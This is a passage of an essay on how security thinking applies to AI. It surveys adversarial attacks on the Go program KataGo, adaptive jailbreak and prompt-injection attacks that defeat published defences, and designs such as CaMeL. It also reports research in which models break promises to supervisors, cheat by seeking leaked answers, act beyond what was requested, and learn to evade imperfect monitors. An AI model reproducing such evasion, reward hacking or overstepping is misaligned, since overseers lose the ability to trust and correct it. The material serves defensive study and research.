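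Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use adaptive attacks, on seven safeguards around a language model. The safeguards didn't fail independently. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard, just as some parts of the missile program were hard for everyone. Based on tests of six safeguards one at a time, the researchers would have expected 47% of attacks to get past all six. When they attacked the six together, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with 65% against the best single safeguard.

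The seventh safeguard was much stronger. On its own it let through 3% of attacks, and all seven together let through 2%, a difference that could easily be chance. But a different kind of attack got past the seventh safeguard 19% of the time, so relying on it alone would also be risky.

### When another layer helps

Yudkowsky accepts extra layers. Coral's first line of defence for passwords is the one-way hash, but she also wants a file system that stops people from reading the password file, in case somebody secretly breaks the hash. These layers use different mechanisms and depend on different assumptions, so neither a mathematical breakthrough against the hash nor a bug in the file system would defeat both.

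The separately stored key that NIST recommends is better than Amber's seven, because reading the disk doesn't reveal it.

Yudkowsky's condition is that extra layers shouldn't make the system harder to understand or give attackers more places to attack. Security products can give attackers more places to attack, since the products themselves have flaws that attackers exploit. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards illustrate how layers can make a system harder to understand. The model refused 8 out of 100 harmless requests with no safeguards and 83 with all seven, including 23 that no safeguard had refused when tested alone.

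Coral also insists on one main defence that should work by itself, with the others as backup. She imagines an amateur who applies twenty home-made codes in sequence, expecting at least one to hold. She says an intern at the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, would crack them all in an afternoon. The codes share a cause of failure because the same amateur designed them all.

Dung and Mai would rather combine several methods, because they doubt that any single one can be reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe. For now, AI developers have little choice, because nobody has built the kind of main defence that Coral wants. But the safety of their systems then depends on how rarely the layers fail together, and tests can't show that this rate is very low. Butler and Finelli raised this objection at NASA about separately written programs, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification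 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. After a million random tests without a joint failure, the true rate could be as high as about three in a million, and an attacker wouldn't choose inputs at random.

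## Go programs trained against known attacks

The board game Go is a good test of whether a defender can become safe by learning from known attacks. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Defending is much easier in Go than on a web server, because a player can only place a stone or pass, the rules settle who has won, and the best programs play far better than people. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, a program could in theory become impossible to exploit without getting any worse at the game.

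The attackers in these experiments had a large advantage because they could play as many games as they liked against a fixed copy of the program, much as malware writers can test their code on an antivirus scanner they have bought.

### Rings of stones

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. Search size is measured in "visits" per move, and KataGo's networks from late 2023 onwards need only about 64 visits to beat the best humans.

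Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program purely to beat KataGo. The attacker first learned to beat a version of KataGo that used no search by getting it to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules at that point. It won 99.9% of these games after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, which made the trick impossible. But when they repeated the training, the new attacker found a different weakness.

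In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker makes a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until too late. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo still predicts a win for many moves after its position is irreversibly lost. This "cyclic attack" won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million.

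The attacking program is so bad at Go that amateurs can beat it. *Beyond the Board* notes that they can also copy its trick to beat KataGo. At least five other strong Go programs have the same weakness.

This is an example of what Yudkowsky calls optimization pressure. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and KataGo had not learned to handle these rings by playing against itself, but a program that searched for ways to make it lose found them.

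### Practising on known positions

KataGo's developers learned of the cyclic attack in December 2022 and had the program play some of its practice games from hand-made positions with rings. These made up 0.08% of the games at first, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more kinds of ring. Training a system on attacks against it is called adversarial training. It resembles adding signatures to an antivirus scanner, except that a neural network may also learn to handle attacks it wasn't trained on.

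The training stopped the original attacker from winning. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the improved KataGo with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker could train against it. This table combines their results with earlier ones from Wang and colleagues. A GPU-day is one day's work for one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100.

| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | Training for the attacker | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits |
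|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 2,223 GPU-days from scratch | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 more GPU-days | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 more GPU-days | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 more GPU-days | 75% |

The last two attackers started from the May 2023 attacker. At 65,536 visits, they won 27% of games against the December network and 56% against the May 2024 network. Even counting all its earlier training, the May 2024 attacker used only 9% as much computing power as the network it beat.

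The May 2024 attacker was probably just better than the one trained for the December network, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that more practice made KataGo worse. Against the December network at 65,536 visits, the May 2024 attacker won 35% of games, while the attacker trained for that network won 27%.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that didn't involve rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position, and here that rule blocks the recapture. The attacker arranges the position so that the blocked recapture brings one of its own lost groups back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and a human could avoid the trap by keeping the two stones. The gift attack won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits, though it did much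 worse when KataGo searched more than about 1,000 visits.

The developers added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the December ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. An attacker using another kind of ring then won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

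Perhaps the list of examples was too short, or KataGo practised on it too rarely. Tseng and colleagues therefore took the 2022 network and went through nine cycles of training KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then training the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But the ninth attacker, trained against the final KataGo, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

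That attacker had the last turn, so a tenth defensive round would probably have stopped it. To better test the protection KataGo had gained from nine rounds, the researchers used an attacker from outside the series. They trained an early version of the original attacker, from before it had discovered rings, against the final KataGo. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo.

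The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring that includes "bamboo joints", each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. A joint is normally strong because the owner can still connect the pairs if the opponent plays in the gap. The attacker leaves many of its own stones open to capture, then threatens to split a joint. KataGo should capture some of those stones to save the ring. Instead it connects the joint, and the attacker captures the whole ring on the next move.

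Another new attacker won 91% of games against an opponent using 512 visits, even though it started each game by passing several times. The attackers used 600 visits, but these two and the gift attacker still won between 55% and 91% of games with only 64, so they could win without searching more than their opponent.

The nine rounds also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go, though it remained superhuman. The undefended 2022 network beat the defended one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

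### A network with a different design

KataGo and the other programs with the weakness probably all used convolutional neural networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. A ring is dangerous only because its stones connect in a loop, often across much of the board.

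Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professional players.

The original attacker beat this program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without any extra training. After retraining, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The retraining took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the Go program itself, so this attack needed much more compute relative to its target than the others did. But its success makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the vulnerability. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

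### Shapes and the idea behind them

The attackers in the nine rounds varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A human player who knows how to beat one of these attacks almost certainly knows how to beat them all, since the main thing is to capture the inside group before losing the ring. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning this general idea, so a new variation could still beat it.

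A ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and with or without a safe internal space, and the group inside it can be alive, dead or undecided. Those four features give 24 combinations, and the ring's location and surroundings add many more. Adding training examples one kind at a time is like fixing bash's parser one malformed function at a time.

The transformer program's mistake can depend on a single stone. In one experiment, the researchers built a position with a ring on a smaller 11×11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they changed one stone so that the ring no longer closed, it correctly gave White only 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it also correctly favored Black in the original position, giving White 6.5%, so a longer search can correct the network's mistake when the danger is close enough.

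Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, found some attacks much harder to copy than others. The December ring attack took more than 20 attempts against KataGo at 512 visits. Pelrine then tried the style of the May 2024 attacker and beat the same network on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits, without computer help during the game. KataGo's training had therefore left a weakness that a person could exploit even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to be superhuman.

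### What the defences achieved

The defences did make attacks harder. The undefended 2022 network had lost 97% of games at 4,096 visits. Against the KataGo trained over nine rounds, at the same number of visits, the attacker that used bamboo joints won only 4% of games, and the one that started by passing won 5%. Both attackers had stopped improving by the end of their training.

But an attacker that has stopped improving can start again. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep searches. The ninth attacker's 42% at 65,536 visits also shows that successful attacks were left to find.

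Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and learning to resist them took only 282, so a more efficient search would let the defender train against many more attacks. A similar approach has helped with language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that training an attacker and a defender together cut one adaptive attack's success rate from 61.6% to 25.3%. However, a more efficient search would also help attackers, who need to find only one weakness that the defender has missed.

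Results on small boards somewhat support the idea that enough training could work. None of the attackers won with its characteristic trick on boards smaller than 11×11. Small boards allow far fewer possible games, and KataGo may already play close to perfectly on an 8×8 board. But the attackers had practised much less on small boards, which may partly explain their failure. Training that covers nearly everything that can happen is also much harder on a full-sized board.

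The researchers also suggest changing how programs learn, for example by training them against a varied population of opponents instead of mostly against themselves. Another option is to let the program keep learning during an attack. All the attackers here trained against copies of KataGo that stayed fixed or changed only occasionally, and they might do worse against one that adapted after each loss.

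*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The mixed network lost 23.9% of games to the original cyclic attacker, compared with 70.4% for a similar network with only convolutional layers. Every game started from a position that already contained a ring, which makes this a hard test of whether the network can handle one. But the researchers didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and the earlier defences had also done well until someone trained new attackers against them.

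In the summer of 2026, KataGo's developers released a network with a new design, based on transformers. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses the network, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that it plays better and misreads complicated fights less often. This is encouraging, but KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to the rings, so we can't conclude from stronger play that it can resist a new attacker. Nobody seems to have published a test in which an attacker trains against the 2026 network.

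## Defending language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection

Like KataGo's defences, defences for language models have often stopped the known attacks but failed against new ones. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, such as an email or web page. Prompt injection matters most for AI agents, which can send emails, move money and delete files.

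### Attacks that adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. Three added wording to the model's prompt, three trained the model on examples of attacks, four used a separate detector to screen text, and two relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. For most of the 12, the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

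The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and let them learn from each attempt. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

Two of the prompting defences were spotlighting, which marks off outside text from the user's request, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 tasks for AI agents with a fixed collection of planted instructions. These fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

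Defences based on training or secrecy did no better. The failure rate of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know about the check and 95% against one who did. The most resistant of the four detectors still failed 71% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the participants succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the participants, since a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded.

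Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, not how much work it takes to break, so the 90% doesn't predict how often a casual attacker would succeed. They think detectors are still useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

### What a fixed test measures

A fixed test contains attacks written before the defence existed, and the designers often used similar examples to build the defence. The score therefore estimates how often the defence stops attacks from that list. A real attacker can try other attacks and reuse any that work. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls 99% a failing grade in application security because the attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

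Even a defence with a mathematical proof can fail if the proof covers only some attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) identified what each of six jailbreak defences assumes. One of them, Erase-and-Check, deletes more and more text from the end of a message and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If an attacker disguises a harmful request by adding a limited amount of text at the end, one of the shortened versions will be the original request. The method therefore catches these attacks at least as often as the filter catches plain harmful requests.

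That guarantee doesn't apply if the harmful meaning runs through the whole message. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreaks of this kind from public sources and tried them on six models that people can run on their own computers. Deleting more text didn't change how many succeeded. Another defence flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and it caught nothing in 3,000 trials because the attacks read like ordinary prose. A third, which checks for signs of harm building up over a conversation, missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

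Nobody had adapted these attacks to the defences. Each defence depended on an assumption about what attacks look like that was false for jailbreaks already in circulation.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in agents that use websites. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, they built 360 attack pages based on ten real sites. The attacker had up to ten rounds to improve the attack for each page and defence. An attack succeeded only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as typing into a fake login page, before the defence raised an alarm. On average, about 92% of attacks succeeded, both against agents that see only the screen and against agents that also read the page's code.

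### A filter that the model can't override

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) did find a defence that held. The researchers put three secrets in a chatbot's hidden instructions and had another AI system try to extract them. They compared nine configurations: no defence, each of six defences alone, all six together, and all except the output filter. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and learned from the replies.

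Five of the six single defences looked fairly good after 25 rounds, but each had leaked nearly everything by round 277. Only the two configurations with the output filter never leaked, in runs of 5,000 attacks each. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions, so an attacker can't persuade it to let a secret through, even if the model has been persuaded to reveal one.

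Relying on the filter means assuming that the developer knows in advance exactly what must not get out, and that the model will repeat it in a form the filter recognises. Deep and colleagues accept that a model could reword or encode a secret. But they also measured leaks by searching for exact text, so a reworded or encoded secret could have passed the filter and counted as no leak. The perfect score therefore depends heavily on how they measured leaks.

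This kind of filter is also of little use against most jailbreaks, because a developer who can list three secrets still can't list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon.

The combination without the output filter did better than the headline result suggests. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, and the scores were too low for any of those leaks to have included a complete secret. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI testing, also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts. This is the deeper solution because a model can't reveal a password it has never seen.

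### Why there is no parameterized query for prompts

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted commands with untrusted text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that the comparison can mislead people into expecting a similar fix. A database handles values and commands differently, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and has no separate mechanism for instructions.

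Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in outside text, or mark that text so it stands out. These methods can make an attack less likely to work, but they don't force the model to ignore the attacker's instructions. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and warns against relying on a denylist of known phrases.

The article advises developers to assume that the model can be fooled and to use ordinary code to limit what it can do. One simple rule is that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. Under this rule, an assistant summarising emails from the public couldn't open the owner's private files.

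### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts the missing boundary outside the model. Willison explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the address and sends the reminder.
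2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email but doesn't show it to the planning model.
3. A second model reads the email and returns Bob's address. This model can't send emails or use any other tools.
4. The software labels the address as untrusted because it came from an email. Labels also record who may see a piece of data, and they stay with any new data made from it.
5. Before sending the reminder, the software checks the label against a security policy. If Bob's address isn't already on a trusted list, it can ask the user to approve the message.

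Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The instructions may completely fool the second model, but it can only return an address. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, and the email can't add one.

The second model could still return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to catch this. Willison's earlier design, from 2023, also separated the two models but had no labels, so it would have sent the reminder to the stranger.

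CaMeL's protection depends on the user's request being trustworthy, the software tracking data correctly and the policies being right, but not on a model recognising an attack. Outside text can still affect which of the steps already in the plan are run. For example, if the program sends one reply when an invoice is overdue and another when it isn't, a false date on the invoice can determine which reply is sent.

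### What the fixed plan costs

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, which makes it slower and more expensive.

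CaMeL did far worse on tasks that need a change of plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need one. They wrote 60 tasks that all do, and that also require the agent to follow some helpful instructions from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks, while GPT-4o with no defence completed 53% when it wasn't under attack.

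Better planning models may reduce this loss. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Those tasks had fewer surprises than Li and colleagues' tasks, so the result doesn't show that stronger models solve the planning problem.

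Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, finds such policies hard to think through and doubts that ordinary users will manage. If the software asks for approval too often, people start approving everything.

CaMeL leaves some attacks uncovered by design. Planted text can still make a summary misleading, since writing a summary requires no forbidden action. CaMeL also treats everything in the user's request as trusted, including text the user pasted from a stranger. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels, indirect signs that can reveal private data, such as an error at a particular moment.

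### Secure agents that are insecure together

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap that arises when several CaMeL agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. It got the applications from a database agent, then wrote a third agent a message containing the summary and a request to send it to Julie.

The researchers had planted instructions in the database. The first two agents correctly treated them as untrusted data. But the third agent treated the coordinator's whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. All three agents used CaMeL's fixed plans, though the researchers had set no security policies.

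The coordinator had the same flaw as a program that pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the repair is similar. Each agent now sends instructions and data separately, and the software refuses any instruction that contains data from a tool. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the repair. The tests used a benchmark's standard attacks, so the argument for the repair matters more than the drop from 0.2% to zero. That argument depends on the software tracking data perfectly, but the software is known to miss some indirect connections.

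Other designs also gain security by restricting agents. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) describes several from 11 researchers, who deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues worry that researchers have tested most of these systems only against fixed attacks, which also made the earlier defences look strong. They ran a small adaptive test on one system, Progent, which checks each action against rules about what the agent may do. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

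This evidence is encouraging but weak. The agent used a small model, the researchers wrote only one kind of adaptive attack, and adapting the attack may have made it less persuasive to the agent. Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attacks from 45% to 27%.

### How hard attacks have become

Training has made the leading models much harder to attack, but it offers no guarantee. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attacks succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

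Attackers succeed more often when they can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Opus 4.5 when it worked as a coding agent. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual rate is lower, which suggests that some targets are much harder to attack than others.

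The newer GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. The researchers warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still work. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test.

The number of attempts an attack needs also differs a lot between models. When Deep and colleagues attacked three models with their normal safety settings but no added defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 100 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 3,000 to reach its worst leak, which included all three secrets. But each model was attacking itself, so Claude may have needed more attempts partly because it was worse at attacking.

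Developers also use classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests and answers. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its Constitutional Classifiers had reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%. In a public test that February, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get past the classifiers, and four completed all eight levels.

Some detectors now also work better against adaptive attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that tracks how a model's internal representation of a message changes as the model processes it. It caught 85% of attacks adapted to it, while earlier detectors that used internal signals caught almost none of the attacks adapted to them. But the detector's designers ran the attacks themselves, on small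 models from 2023.

David C also recommends logging what a model reads, writes and does, because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack, and the failed attempts may expose it. Attackers can avoid some of these logged failures by practising elsewhere. In Zhang and colleagues' web-agent tests, attacks that worked on one agent could also work on others without changes.

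## Does the comparison with computer security fit AI alignment?

Lessons from computer security clearly apply to jailbreaks and prompt injections, where a person is trying to make the model misbehave. Yudkowsky also wants to apply them to alignment, where there may be no attacker. Supporters of the comparison accept that it isn't exact. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* says that an AI that turns out as intended shouldn't be an adversary. But building one takes similar scrutiny, because someone has to ask whether the system could reach its goal in a clever and unexpected way.

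The argument for the comparison has four premises:

1. Rare bad states matter when something is searching for them.
2. Training an AI system is such a search, and a capable system carries out more searches of its own, even if nobody is hostile.
3. Designers therefore can't rely on having imagined the bad states.
4. People may be unable to correct some early failures.

### What selection does to small probabilities

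The first premise is the point about optimization pressure from Yudkowsky's 2017 essay for MIRI. Garrabrant (2018) expressed this idea in simple mathematics in *Optimization Amplifies*. A random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which is the chance of a number above 4 or below −4.) If someone draws a million such numbers and keeps the largest, it will almost certainly exceed 4, because on average about 32 of the million do.

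Strong selection also magnifies the effect of small errors in the target. Suppose the numbers are random, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the pick is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1, but with a million it is almost certainly near 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. If the target changes to 0.501, the odds hardly change with ten numbers, but with a million the pick is now almost certainly near 0. Similarly, a small mistake in what developers reward could matter little in a weak system and a great deal in a strong one.

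A search can only find what exists, though. Garrabrant's essay opens with the number 82,000, which can be written with only 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. Nobody had found a number above 1 that also works in base 6, and a rough statistical argument suggests there isn't one. A reader objected that even a superintelligence couldn't find a number that doesn't exist, so the example works against Garrabrant. Yudkowsky's essay makes the same exception for programs with no bad states. The first premise is therefore close to a mathematical fact, but it doesn't establish whether a particular AI system has bad states or whether anything is looking for them.

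### Does training look for flaws?

Training repeatedly adjusts a neural network to score better on some measure, which amounts to searching among possible networks for one with a high score, however it gets that score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that was trained to earn points in a boat-racing game. It went in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task.

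Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who is much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, argued in 2023 that training still isn't like facing an attacker. If a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers adapt until it blocks almost none. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, the mathematics of training won't change in response and make the method less effective. Pope also pointed out that most fields aren't like computer security, and thought that machine learning has so many strange results that we should distrust intuitions from any other field. To show how badly the security mindset fits some tasks, Pope imagined a parenting book on provably ensuring that your children have exactly the goals you intend.

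One reply to Pope was that parents do use security thinking when they childproof a house. They lock the cupboard rather than try to guess which bottle a toddler will open. The toddler means no harm but searches the house thoroughly. This is a good example of security thinking without an enemy, but it only partly answers Pope, who was writing about giving children good values rather than keeping them physically safe.

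Pope's 99% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. If it means that one training run in 100 produces an AI with bad values, 100 independent runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one such AI. If it means that a single AI behaves well in 99% of situations, further training can reinforce its bad behavior in the other 1%.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses how this could happen. The agent earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the reward is 10 points and the penalty is 20, and the agent completes the task 40% of the time if it follows the rules and 90% if it breaks them. Following the rules earns 4 points on average. If the monitor catches 20% of violations, breaking the rules earns 9 − 4 = 5 points, so training favours breaking them. If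 the monitor catches 30%, breaking the rules earns only 3 points, so training favours following them. But training also rewards violations that the monitor misses. If the agent learns to get caught only 10% of the time, breaking the rules earns 7 points.

Training in this example has much the same effect as an attacker who adapts to the monitor, even though nobody wants to beat it. Baum concludes that more training can make such a system less safe. But a good enough monitor or a large enough penalty would reverse this result.

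Pope accepted that users attack deployed models, and that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. Pope and Yudkowsky both want to avoid building such an AI. They disagree about how hard that is, and about whether developers need to think like security professionals while choosing what to reward.

### What recent models learned from their rewards

Gui's experiments in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) support the claim that training finds solutions nobody intended. Gui gave AI coding models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, after removing the answers from the test environment and cutting off the internet. Nearly every model still tried to find a copy of the answer on some tasks, mostly the hardest ones. Gui chose tasks that were likely to provoke cheating, so the results don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training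 environments that accidentally contained the answers. This is plausible, but the experiment tested only finished models.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, followed a model during training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to know whether a model does what its developers want or what it thinks will score well. These are hard to tell apart, because a good grader rewards what the developers want. They therefore took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and gave two copies of each version opposite beliefs:

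1. They trained one copy on invented documents that described the automatic grader as rewarding task completion at all costs, and OpenAI's leaders as wanting honesty.
2. They trained the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that required a restricted tool, and had them promise a supervisor not to use it.

An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. The researchers also tested the models with harmless preferences about coding style. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users and developers, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less.

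The size of the trend varied between tests. These versions also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gave the released o3, so the experiment shows what training for ability alone can do, not how the released model behaves.

Reward hacking can also generalise. The same researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat. Its coding style shifted by 86 percentage points towards whatever it believed the grader liked, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, reports that a similar model based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less. It also warns against treating reward hacking and reward-seeking as the same thing, because a model can learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering what the grader likes.

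Developers can reduce the problem. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses runs without cheating to restrict how training can change a model. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, the method delayed the use of shortcuts and better preserved performance. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. This is good news, but Baum's analysis gives a reason to check whether the drop is only in how often cheating is caught.

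*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that reward hacking is a structural consequence of training capable models on imperfect measures. It also concludes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, doesn't correct the failures studied. Even so, the unintended solutions in these experiments are mostly easy shortcuts. They are strong evidence that models learn to exploit mistakes in what developers reward, but much weaker evidence that training tends to produce an AI with hostile long-term goals.

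### Requests that nobody can fully specify

Schneier has also written about AI failures that involve no attacker. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, discuss AI agents that meet a request in a way the user never wanted, even though the user and the AI are both trying to cooperate. For example, an agent that finds a flight sold out might break into the airline's database to force a booking. Schneier and Raghavan exclude prompt injection, because it involves somebody tricking the agent.

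They doubt that more careful instructions can solve this, because people always leave most of what they want unsaid. They borrow a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. A person would normally guess what the question meant, but a designer can't list in advance every way to misread a request.

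The flight example is hypothetical. In their milder real example, Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. It found the bug, but also opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and started a local web server, none of which Willison had asked for.

Pope responds to this kind of problem by arguing that modern models are much better than older systems at inferring what people mean, because they learn from a huge amount of human writing. The system controlling the boat in the racing game had no concept of a race. Better inference is a real improvement, but a model can understand a rule and still break it. Højmark and colleagues found that the late o3 version sometimes broke its promise even when its reasoning acknowledged the conflict.

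### Proof of concept or get out

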